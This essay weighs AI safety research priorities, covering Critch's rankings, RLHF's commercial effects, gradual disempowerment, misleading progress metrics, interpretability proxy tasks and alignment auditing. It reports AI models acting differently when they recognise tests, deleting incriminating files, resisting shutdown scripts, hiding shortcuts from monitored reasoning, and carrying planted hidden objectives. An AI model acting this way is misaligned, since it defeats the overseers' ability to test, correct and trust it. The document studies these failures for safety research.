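In 2020, Critch asked who would use the results of different kinds of AI research. He developed his views while he and David Krueger were writing ARCHES, a long research agenda on AI and human survival. He gave each of ten research areas a score out of ten for how much new contributions would help prevent human extinction or a comparably bad outcome. Six of the areas show the pattern.

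| Research area | Score | Most important expected use |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | Companies release products sooner |
| Learning human preferences | 1 | Companies design products and advertisements that people respond to |
| Training many AI agents together | 2 | Companies deploy fleets of interacting machines |
| Algorithms for group decisions | 7 | Societies set rules for companies and automated systems |
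| Interpretability | 8 | Developers, regulators and rival institutions check one another's systems |
| Accountability | 8 | The public holds companies responsible for what they build |

Research areas with low scores help companies do what they already want to do, while those with high scores help other people make demands of companies. If researchers have already shown how to meet a safety requirement, a company will find it harder to tell a government that the requirement is impossible.

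A reader who had worked for a medical equipment maker doubted that governments needed research on accountability to regulate AI. Regulators of medical devices already require extensive documentation and can block a product if they object to what they find. The reader thought governments could do the same for AI without new research. If that is right, governments lack only the political will, and research on accountability deserves a lower score.

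Critch's scores are his own judgements, and Christiano objected to the low value Critch gave to alignment research in general. Developers who can control what their systems are trying to do are less likely to cause a disaster nobody wanted. Critch accepted that solving many problems requires alignment, but thought that progress on it would also leave less time to agree on international rules.

### The case of ChatGPT

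OpenAI's work on human feedback shows how hard it is to predict who will use a result. Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, describes how people who wanted to make AI safe helped to speed it up in *What just happened?* (2026), a series of essays on the history of alignment research. Some of them developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) alongside proposals for supervising systems more capable than people. RLHF also made language models much better products. OpenAI found that its raters preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of a model more than 100 times larger.

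Another project, WebGPT, let a language model browse the internet. Ngo recalls a colleague presenting it as alignment research, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several safety-minded researchers joined. According to Ngo, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and a former member of the WebGPT team described ChatGPT as WebGPT without the web. The researchers wanted to make a more honest model, but the product that followed drew many billions of dollars into AI.

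Christiano has argued that RLHF mattered little to ChatGPT's impact, because training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well. Ngo replies that in OpenAI's comparison, people preferred a smaller model trained with RLHF to a much larger one trained on examples.

Christiano also argued that holding progress back would create an overhang, a store of easy improvements that developers would later use up all at once. On this view, it is safer for companies to spend heavily on AI early, because that leaves less room for a sudden jump. Ngo objects that safety researchers applied this reasoning to whichever input they wanted to speed up, and assumed that some other input would limit progress later. If people speed up algorithms, investment and public interest together, little is left to slow progress down.

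Ngo complains that a community that set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities did the reverse, though he doesn't claim to know whether faster progress has been bad for the world. A commenter replied that capabilities may have been easier to advance, and that drawing attention to AGI was bound to make some people race towards it. If so, it isn't clear that any available strategy would have produced a better balance. Another reader thought the world was better off with Anthropic in it, even though it had accelerated AI.

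*Did the alignment community underestimate its power?*, a response to Ngo, quotes four mistakes that Ngo thinks the field is now repeating. One is doing alignment research that closely resembles capabilities research, especially building automated alignment researchers. The warning applies to Greenblatt's projects and Google DeepMind's agenda, since an AI system that can do alignment research can probably also help build its successor.

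### Solving a part while the whole fails

Suppose alignment research succeeds in making every AI system do what its operator wants. A company uses such systems to replace its staff one job at a time, and its rivals do the same to keep up. People earn less, so businesses have less reason to make what they want. The government collects less tax from workers and more from the owners of AI, so it has less reason to listen to voters. People lose much of their influence without any AI system disobeying its operator.

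*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that a process like this could end in catastrophe. People influence economies and states deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also because those systems can't function without people. In the United States, pay for labour has been about 60% of economic output for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI does most of the work, both kinds of influence weaken together.

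In a milder version of the outcome, people stay rich but no longer decide what the economy is for. In a more extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and many can't afford necessities.

The obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. For example, a government could tax AI profits and give everyone an income, which would keep people fed but leave them dependent on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the decline.

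An alignment researcher who tests one system at a time can't see how AI systems together affect society. The work may still be necessary, but it is worth less than it seems if nobody solves that part of the problem. It could even do harm, because organisations will hand over decisions faster to systems they trust. Critch made a similar point about giving everyone a more capable and obedient assistant, which increases what each person can do without making society as a whole any better at surviving.

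Critch also used numbers to show how much can change between one system and a whole society. Suppose people carry out an AI operation a million times, and a single failure would be disastrous. If the risks are independent, each operation must be about 99.99994% safe for there to be even a 55% chance that nothing goes wrong. A safety rate of 99.99% would look excellent in a laboratory, but over a million operations it would mean about 100 failures on average.

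One reply to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that labour's share of output stayed stable through a century of automation, which suggests that economies adapt. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, whereas AI could compete with people at nearly all mental work. Another reply comes from Christiano, who suggested in response to Critch that AI systems which represent people's interests well could help them understand and improve institutions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long halt of the kind MIRI's team wants would make that assumption false. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would be consistent with it but would give people longer to respond.

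The wider view also leads to different research. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much of the economy AI systems account for, how many major corporate decisions they make, and whether voting still changes what governments do. They also suggest AI delegates that argue for people's interests. Rules that limit AI's influence might help for a while, but a country that adopts them alone could fall behind countries that don't.

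### Bad timing and duplication

The value of a project also depends on its counterfactual impact, which is how much better things go than they would have without it. Suppose a researcher builds a monitoring tool that a company would otherwise have built nine months later. The researcher sees a finished tool in daily use, but the project contributed only the extra nine months of protection. Those months may be worth as much as the tool itself if the first dangerous system arrives during them, but they are worth almost nothing if it arrives afterwards.

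Critch expected research on robustness, human preferences and the training of many agents together to be hardly neglected by 2030, because businesses need all three. Someone who reviewed his ranking agreed that commercial incentives were strong, and put the chance of a catastrophic failure to align AI with its users' intentions at only about 10% without extra effort from people worried about the long-term future. On that estimate, the extra effort can lower the risk by ten percentage points at most. That effort could reduce the risk far more if Christiano is right that building AI as fast as possible would carry roughly a 50% risk of takeover.

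Some good work will be too late. Wentworth thinks there is no substitute for years of technical study, so training new people for the hard problems takes years before the research begins. If the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts are right, most of these people would finish training after superhuman AI researchers arrive. Recruiting people who already have the skills avoids part of the delay, but they still have to learn the field and solve the problem.

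The idea that somebody else would do the work anyway is also easy to misuse. Ngo suspects that the people who launched ChatGPT reasoned this way, and notes that whoever would have launched it instead was most likely another group of safety-minded researchers using the same justification. If three developers could each release a similar product, each might correctly believe that holding back alone would change nothing, because the other two would go ahead. But if all three held back, they might delay the release by a year. Because the group can make a difference even when each developer's counterfactual impact is zero, Ngo suggests asking which policy the whole field should follow.

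Researchers also get no visible reward for withholding ideas. In early 2023, members of ACS, Kulveit's research group at Charles University, discussed improving language models by giving them space to write down their thoughts and software to help them act as agents. They decided not to publish the ideas because both looked like easy ways to make AI more capable. Other developers soon built both, so the decision probably delayed little, and it earned the group almost no credit. Funders who look for results will favour researchers who publish such ideas over those who withhold them.

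### When the larger model is wrong

A broad strategic model can mislead people more than a narrow view can, because one mistaken assumption can change every conclusion that depends on it. Yudkowsky originally predicted a much more sudden takeoff than the one now under way. To anyone who shared that prediction, experiments on weak systems looked like a distraction from theory. Someone with no view about takeoff who was just interested in language models might have learned more that was relevant to today's systems.

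The damage from a narrow view also depends on what people do first. In comments on the opening essay of *What just happened?* (2026), Dai criticised MIRI for planning to build a self-improving AI with a small team. Ngo questioned whether that was still the plan by 2016, and added that MIRI's first step was to develop a theory of agents. If the rest of the plan was wrong, the theory would do little harm, though some readers thought a good enough theory could also speed up AI.

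Ngo traces the decision of OpenAI's founders to start by building AI to an early email from Altman to Elon Musk. Altman wrote that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so someone other than Google should do it first. His conclusion is reasonable if the assumption is true, but if it was false, the founders added a powerful competitor to a race that people could have slowed down.

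## Why progress measures fail and how proxy tasks try to repair them

Funders who reward visible results tend to favour easy problems, partly because nobody can measure what matters most, which is whether a project makes the arrival of advanced AI go better. That outcome will happen only once, and too late to help anyone choose between today's projects. The AI systems that matter most don't exist yet, so researchers have to test their methods on weaker ones. A model may also behave better if it detects that it is being tested. Cancer trials don't have these problems, because doctors can follow many patients, future patients will resemble them, and measuring a tumour doesn't change its size.

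Most other branches of machine learning have a number to improve. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) notes that people who design model architectures try to lower perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and people who work on efficiency try to get more output per second from the same hardware. Alignment has no such number. Marks thinks that as a result, junior researchers are unsure what to work on, nobody can tell which approaches are working, and everyone defers to a few senior people who disagree with each other.

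Researchers therefore use substitute measures, and several of the best-known ones have misled them.

### A test that the model recognised

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic gave it 100 invented scenarios in which it could benefit from doing something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11% of them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the new model misbehaved in none, but more than 80% of the time it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

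Anthropic's researchers then tried to suppress this awareness. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. In a technique called steering, researchers look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to an idea, and add or subtract that direction to strengthen or weaken the idea. Anthropic's researchers got one such direction by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". Subtracting this direction should make the model less inclined to treat a scenario as fiction.

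The researchers tried 14 directions, and weakening any of them made the model mention tests less often. Weakening some had no effect on its behaviour, but weakening others brought the misbehaviour back, at rates of up to 8–9%. Ten random directions of similar strength produced no misbehaviour, which suggests that the effect didn't come just from disturbing the model. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. After the researchers weakened a direction related to testing, it deleted the files. The model may therefore recognise some tests without saying so, and counting how often it mentions tests would miss those cases.

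Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 had really improved, but that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised its misbehaviour rate from zero to only a few percent, while Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in more than 40% of them. In a test about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. The 8–9% figure is the highest result from 14 directions, so it isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave if it believed every scenario was real. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that some directions contained a little of the model's ethics as well as its awareness of tests.

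Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, also had doubts and could not rule out that awareness explained part of its low rate of deception. For its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation that the model had recognised the scenarios so often that Anthropic no longer trusted them to show how it would behave in a real emergency.

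### Better scores for sparse autoencoders

In 2024, interpretability researchers put much of their effort into sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small neural network that translates a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, almost all of which are zero. Researchers hoped that each latent would stand for one idea people could recognise, so that they could read a model's state from the few nonzero latents.

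In the basic version, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out, an encoder turns the activations *x* into latents *h*, and a decoder turns the latents back into an approximation *x̂*:

*h* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)  and  *x̂* = *W*_d *h* + *b*_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts the weights *W* and *b* to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*h*‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy.

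Researchers judged new sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs mainly by how well they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. One common score measures how much worse the model predicts text when researchers replace its activations with the SAE's approximation. Suppose the model's prediction error is normally 2, rises to 12 when researchers set the activations to zero, and is 2.5 with the approximation. The approximation avoids 9.5 points of that 10-point increase, so the SAE scores 95%.

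A high score doesn't mean that people can understand the latents. In theory, an SAE of unlimited size could give every possible set of activations its own latent. It would reconstruct them all perfectly with one active latent at a time but explain nothing. The pressure towards sparsity also distorts the concepts that latents represent. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE can activate one latent for a pig instead of two by having one latent for pigs and another for all other mammals. Anyone who used the second latent to find text about mammals would miss the text about pigs.

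Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures, some of which are closer to practical uses. Better scores on the traditional measures did not reliably lead to better scores on the others. The Matryoshka design, for example, was slightly worse at reconstruction but did best on five of the eight measures, including several that test whether an SAE keeps separate ideas apart.

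Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on the practical task of recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. They compared them with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations. The researchers expected a classifier based on a few meaningful latents to cope better with unfamiliar requests, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental features of the training data. They trained both kinds on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some with jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) that the classifiers had not seen.

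The linear probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A classifier that used a single latent couldn't fit even its training data. With about 20 latents, it did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAEs did help the group find flaws in its data, such as formatting that differed between harmful and harmless requests, but Smith and colleagues still decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

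One critic objected that the experiment mainly tested whether classifiers built from a few concepts work better on new data. They might not, even if SAEs found exactly the right concepts. Smith and colleagues made the related point that a model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. This result alone would not have made them change course, but other groups had also reported disappointing results when they used SAEs to classify text, steer models or remove dangerous knowledge.

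The newer measures also have problems. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six SAEBench measures and advised researchers to stop using two of them. At one setting, scores on both fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. The Matryoshka design ranked first on five measures, including these two, so the evidence for it is weaker than it first looked.

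Chanin also trained four similar SAE designs three times each, with different random starting points. On several measures, a different design scored best in each of the three rounds. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the four designs, and four of those seven were the old reconstruction scores. Researchers can measure reconstruction precisely but don't know how much it matters, and many of the scores that better reflect what they want are too noisy to distinguish similar designs.

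### Safety benchmarks that track capability

A safety score can also rise simply because a model is more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens, using the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the benchmarks on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation ranges from −100%, when the rankings are exactly reversed, to 100%, when they are identical.

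The table gives some of the results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
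| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people have written | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful or power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first four safety benchmarks resemble capability tests at least as much as capability tests resemble each other. Ren and colleagues found this problem in around half of the safety benchmarks they examined. They call presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing", whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

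Calibration, or expressing the right amount of confidence, shows how the confusion can arise. A common measure is the Brier score, for which lower is better. Suppose one model is 90% confident in its answers and gets 90% of them right, while another is 60% confident and gets 60% right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but in a simple version of the score, the first gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second gets 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, because the score also rewards accuracy. Across the language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

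Ren and colleagues advise researchers to leave problems that larger models will solve anyway and work on those that persist or get worse, such as sycophancy. This is useful advice about counterfactual impact, but a high correlation with capability doesn't prove that larger models will solve a problem. The most capable model in a group may rank first for truthfulness and still not be truthful enough to trust with dangerous work. The models in the study are old now, and the correlations may have changed. Ren and colleagues also call alignment theory counterproductive as a guide to safety research, but their data show only that it is hard to guess which benchmarks track capability.

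In a later paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems invent training methods that improve scores on several public safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving general ability. The best methods greatly reduced the faults they targeted, across ten kinds of failure. This approach makes it harder to present general ability as safety, but models may still learn to do well on the benchmarks without becoming safer elsewhere. Similarly, a model penalised for discussing shortcuts in its written reasoning may stop mentioning them but keep taking them, so a score based on that reasoning would improve even if the model's behaviour stayed the same.

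### Google DeepMind's proxy tasks

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced a change of approach. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour by what happens inside it, and the team had aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It now wanted to work directly on problems that matter for the safe arrival of AGI, and to check its progress on tasks possible with today's models. Nanda (2025), who leads the team, presented the change in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

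Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* tells researchers to name their real goal, which it calls a North Star, and then choose a proxy task that gives evidence of progress towards it. If success on the task wouldn't change their minds about how close they are to the goal, they need another task. They should try the simplest methods first.

The Sonnet 4.5 experiment is the team's main example, and it shows what each step requires:

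1. **Name the real goal.** Developers want to know how well aligned future models are. A nearer goal is to stop models behaving differently when somebody tests them.
2. **Choose a proxy task.** Researchers take a current model that behaves well because it recognises tests, and try to suppress that recognition. This task became possible only in 2025, because earlier models rarely showed such behaviour.
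3. **Start with simple methods.** More realistic tests would be an obvious solution, but models can recognise text written by AI, which rules out most cheap ways of producing them. Steering is also simple. According to the team, the best direction came from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better despite years of work on them.
4. **Ask whether success would change your mind.** It shouldn't if the model merely stops mentioning tests, since several directions had that effect without changing its conduct. Misbehaviour that reappears is better evidence, provided that the steering didn't cause it. The random directions help to check this.

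The fourth step also shows that researchers shouldn't choose directions by how much misbehaviour each one produces. If they did, they would probably end up with directions that make a model misbehave, and would learn nothing about its real tendencies. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the steering, thinks researchers should optimise only the suppression of awareness and measure the rate of misbehaviour without optimising for it.

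The SAE work fails the same test. The DeepMind team says it learned little in its first six months about whether SAEs could make a model's activations understandable, even though its reconstruction scores improved. Nobody knew how low the error had to be, or what a smaller error would make possible. The team learned more from the practical tests, including that SAEs are good at discovering things researchers had not thought to look for.

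The advice to start simply comes partly from a study of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. To find out whether this was a sign of misalignment, Google DeepMind's researchers read the model's written reasoning. They found that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they told it clearly that shutdown took priority, it always complied. They didn't need to examine its activations. But the evaluation group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even after the same clarification, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

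A proxy task can also mislead. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test made up of such admissions and still miss a model that lies without writing one. Google DeepMind therefore advises researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed on the task without achieving the real goal, and to replace the task when this happens. If no good proxy exists yet, the team usually prefers to wait for more suitable models.

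A commenter was less confident that today's models are good stand-ins for dangerous ones. Researchers can sometimes extract a secret by starting a model's answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and letting it continue. The commenter expected this to work less well as models get smarter, so the best method on a current model could be the wrong one to develop. The commenter thought it would be better to build a test model that knows about the trick and resists it. Neel Nanda's team agrees that such artificial models are good for testing a specific prediction, but doubts that results from exploring them freely will apply elsewhere.

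### Can a measurable task displace understanding?

Critics of the pivot worry that projects will be judged only by the task. Work on a model's internals is slow and expensive, and it now has to compete with cheap methods that ignore the internals. Projects would probably survive only if they beat those methods, regardless of whether they explained anything new about how models reason.

The DeepMind team replies that a proxy task can itself test understanding. If researchers claim that a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations, they can predict that removing this direction will make the model comply with harmful requests, and then try it. A project that aims to explain something needs a prediction that can fail, as this one can, but it doesn't always have to beat another method. This answers much of the criticism, but only if reviewers and managers also accept a successful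 prediction as progress.

The time limits are harder to defend. For projects that begin from curiosity, the team recommends exploring for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that can confirm the findings. If researchers can't find one, they should generally move on, after one extension at most. Yet Lindsey's team began its work on Sonnet 4.5 without a proxy task, curious about what would happen if it steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. In a related project, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is before they found anything they could test. Lindsey finds tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way.

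The DeepMind team reports these examples itself. It thinks Lindsey's group can reasonably take a looser approach because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is much to discover. It also admits that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that its own members disagree about how much of it to do. But the team believes most interpretability researchers already prefer to follow their curiosity, so the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good on a practical problem. It finds it hard to tell how many people are pursuing complete reverse-engineering.

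### The dispute over auditing scores

Marks wants a shared score for a whole area of research, which is more ambitious than a task for each project. Alignment auditing means searching a model for hidden goals and other worrying behaviour. Anthropic had tried this as a game. It trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate without telling them what it was. A human team can play only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic then built AI agents that carry out audits, which can repeat the game as often as researchers like, with or without a particular tool.

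Marks proposed in August 2025 that the job of auditing researchers should be to build tools that raise the agents' success rate on a standard set of tests. For example, some researchers who develop methods for finding differences between two versions of a model usually judge those methods by whether the results look plausible. Marks would ask whether the method helps an agent discover that a model trained to write insecure code has also become misaligned in other ways.

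Richard Ngo, who also objects to DeepMind's pivot on wider grounds, strongly disagreed with Marks. He argued that great science produces new concepts, and that a metric designed for the old ones can't measure them. If physicists after Galileo had agreed on a number to improve, they would have missed most of the later progress, because they couldn't have known which number mattered. He thought a bad metric was worse than none because it misleads people. He even welcomed some of the problems Marks wanted to solve. He thought new researchers should be unsure what to work on, because the field is confusing.

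Marks answered that measurement and understanding can support each other, as when atomic physicists showed that their theories were right by building a bomb far more powerful for its weight than earlier physicists would have thought possible. Marks agreed that bad metrics do harm, but was defending a particular metric and wanted Ngo to explain what was wrong with it. The bomb is a better example of checking a theory than of choosing a target in advance, since physicists needed the theory to know that such a weapon was worth attempting. Marks thinks that problems set after a discovery are valuable, but that good problems set beforehand are even better. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether people already understand auditing well enough to set good problems in advance.

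Others raised more specific objections. Ryan Greenblatt, who found the proposal reasonable overall, worried that the test models would differ too much from the ones he fears. Provoking current models and watching what they do works very well because they are bad at keeping secrets, but he doesn't expect that to work on the most dangerous systems. The safety researcher Fabien Roger thought a method usually either solves a test model or fails completely, so raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 60% would mean little. He saw most of the value in building test models that defeat every existing method. Another commenter would hesitate to trust a new model that had passed an audit, even if the auditors had found every planted fault in the test models, because a capable system might exploit whatever they didn't know how to look for.

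Marks had already listed some of these weaknesses. When he made the proposal, only one good test model existed for open-ended audits. The researchers had used it both to improve their agents and to grade them, so good grades might not have carried over to other models. Marks also estimated that building the test model had taken one person 8 to 12 months of full-time work, though a similar one might now take six weeks to three months.

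Marks and colleagues have since supplied many more. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. The models don't admit to their behaviours when asked directly. The researchers included both subtle and obvious behaviours and used several training methods, so a tool is less likely to succeed just by exploiting the peculiarities of one model. They also built an agent that audits the models with different sets of tools, which lets them compare the tools as Marks had suggested.

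All 56 models still have faults that researchers planted. Marks had warned that tools developed only on such models might fail on real ones, and suggested testing agents on released models with known faults, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users too much. An agent that found this fault without a hint would provide evidence that can't come from planted faults. But users noticed this fault, so even this test would provide little evidence about whether agents can find faults that a model hides from its users.

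## How to choose between problems without a reliable metric

Most research directions have no tests as good as those for auditing, and even a good proxy task can't show how much a method would matter or whether anyone would use it. A researcher can still estimate these things roughly and find out which estimates the choice depends on.

### Scoring a direction

A researcher can write Stein-Perlman's weighting of scenarios as a formula for a direction's value *V*:

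*V* = *p*₁*r*₁ + *p*₂*r*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*r*ₙ

Here *p* is the probability of a scenario and *r* is the reduction in the risk of catastrophe, in percentage points, if that scenario happens. The reduction already allows for failure, for results that nobody uses, and for duplication:

*r* = full effect × chance of success × chance of use × chance that nobody else does it in time

Suppose a monitoring method would remove 10 points of risk if it worked and every leading company used it. It has a 50% chance of working, companies have an 80% chance of using it, and there is a 50% chance that nobody else would build it in time. Then *r* is 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 2 points. For work that does more harm than good, the full effect is negative.

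A single researcher could use the formula as follows:

1. List a few scenarios that would favour different directions, and give each a probability.
2. Estimate *r* for each direction in each scenario.
3. Multiply by the probabilities and add up the results.
4. Work out how far each estimate would have to move to change the ranking.
5. Look for cheap evidence about the estimates that could change it.
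6. Begin the leading direction with a small test, and write down beforehand what result would be a reason to stop.

The following example is invented, and its reductions are far larger than one person could achieve. Direction X is a tool for monitoring AI agents, and direction Y is a theory of how AI systems come to have goals. AI far more capable than people arrives within three years in the short scenario, in three to ten years in the medium one, and later in the long one.

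| | Short | Medium | Long | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Risk removed by X (points) | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.34 |
| Risk removed by Y (points) | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 1.15 |

X ranks first, but the totals mean little by themselves because every input is a guess. It is more useful to know how much a guess must change to reverse the ranking. If the probability of the medium scenario stays at 30%, Y ranks above X once the probability of the long scenario exceeds about 23%. Y also ranks above X if it removes 6 points in the long scenario instead of 5, or if X removes only 1.6 in the short one.

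The crossover matters more than the totals because it shows which disagreements affect the choice. Someone who shares Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation puts the long scenario far above 23% and should choose Y, while someone who agrees with Kokotajlo puts it well below 23% and should choose X. Neither needs a more exact forecast. Close to the crossover, a wrong probability makes little difference. If the long scenario should have had 25%, choosing X gives up only 0.15 points, compared with 1.85 points if it should have had 50%.

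Better information can be worth more than the gap between the two directions. A researcher who knew which scenario would happen would choose X in the short and medium ones and Y in the long one, for an expected reduction of 2.3 points. That is 0.96 points more than X alone, so forecasting could add at most that much. The researcher only needs to know whether the long scenario will happen. Learning whether AI will arrive in two years or in six would not help, since X is better either way.

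Real forecasts are less reliable, and they take time. Suppose a study could predict whether the long scenario will happen and would be right 80% of the time. Acting on the prediction would remove an expected 1.88 points, or 0.54 more than choosing X at once. But if research removes risk in proportion to the time spent on it, a researcher who spent more than about 29% of their time on the study would remove less risk than by choosing X at once.

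### Which scenarios to aim at

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2017), then at the Future of Humanity Institute, used nearly the same formula in a talk on AI timelines. He multiplied a scenario's likelihood by leverage, which is roughly how much difference a year of someone's best work would make in that scenario. But he warned against simply picking the highest product, because leverage falls as other people take the best opportunities. Suppose, in the invented example, that one team already works on X and a second team would add only half as much there. The second team would remove 0.67 points by working on X and 1.15 by working on Y, so it should choose Y even if the two teams agree on every number.

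Cotton-Barratt wanted the field to discuss what mix of work it needs, so that each person could look for a gap they were suited to fill. He thought most projects should still have one main scenario in mind, because people who look for work that is vaguely good on any timeline may miss the best opportunities. In the example, a direction that removed 1 point in every scenario would score 1.0, less than either X or Y.

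Work aimed at one scenario can do damage in another. Cotton-Barratt imagined a campaign announcing that AI would definitely arrive in five years. If AI took 25, people would remember the false alarm and ignore later warnings.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Forethought estimates that the future is worth 30–50% more if AI fully automates its own research by 2035 than if it does so by 2027, and 55–90% more than if it does so by 2045. The main reasons are that very early AI makes an extreme concentration of power more likely, and that late AI gives authoritarian governments such as China's more influence.

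Ignoring how likely each timeline is, someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point on the 2035 timeline should therefore focus on the 2027 timeline only if they could reduce the risk there by more than about 1.5 points. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well pass this threshold. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, have the most leverage on timelines of more than ten years, where humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover.

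In the invented example, X scores 1.45 and Y scores 1.02 with the midpoints of Forethought's ranges, so X's lead grows. But Forethought calls its note rough, and readers who disagree about China's influence would get a different correction.

People also find it harder to tell what will be useful in the distant future. In the Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, Cotton-Barratt calls this near-sightedness and warns that work for distant scenarios may turn out to be confused. If the theory in direction Y has only a 60% chance of fitting the AI that eventually arrives, and the 5-point estimate ignored this, the reduction falls to 3 points and Y's score to 0.75. The article suggested that researchers could spend years making deep neural networks safe, only for AGI to use some other design. The leading systems of 2026 are still deep neural networks, so people can also be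 too quick to dismiss long-term work.

### Neglected problems and diminishing returns

Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, often judge a problem by its importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much good solving the problem would do. Tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more person would increase the effort. Suppose 200 people work on one problem and 20 on another, and doubling the effort on either would do the same amount of good. One more person would increase the effort by 0.5% on the first problem and 5% on the second, so they would do about ten times as much good on the second.

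This arithmetic assumes that each doubling of effort produces the same amount of progress. In a post for the Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt argues that this is roughly true of fields with many separate problems, where people tend to take the easiest opportunities first. New drugs in the United States, for example, have accumulated at a fairly steady rate while research spending has grown exponentially. He also cites a study that found that progress in young fields grows with the square root of effort. If that applied to both problems, the smaller one's advantage would fall from tenfold to about threefold.

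The logarithmic rule also helps to estimate counterfactual impact, because it shows how quickly the head start from one person's work shrinks as the field grows. An extra year of work adds 0.1% to a field with 1,000 researcher-years behind it, but amounts to only 0.05% once the total has doubled.

Early work matters most if dangerous AI arrives soon. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that people might be neglecting scenarios where AI comes soon, which were relatively unlikely but would leave no time for later work. In 2026 such scenarios look much more likely, but they are also much less neglected.

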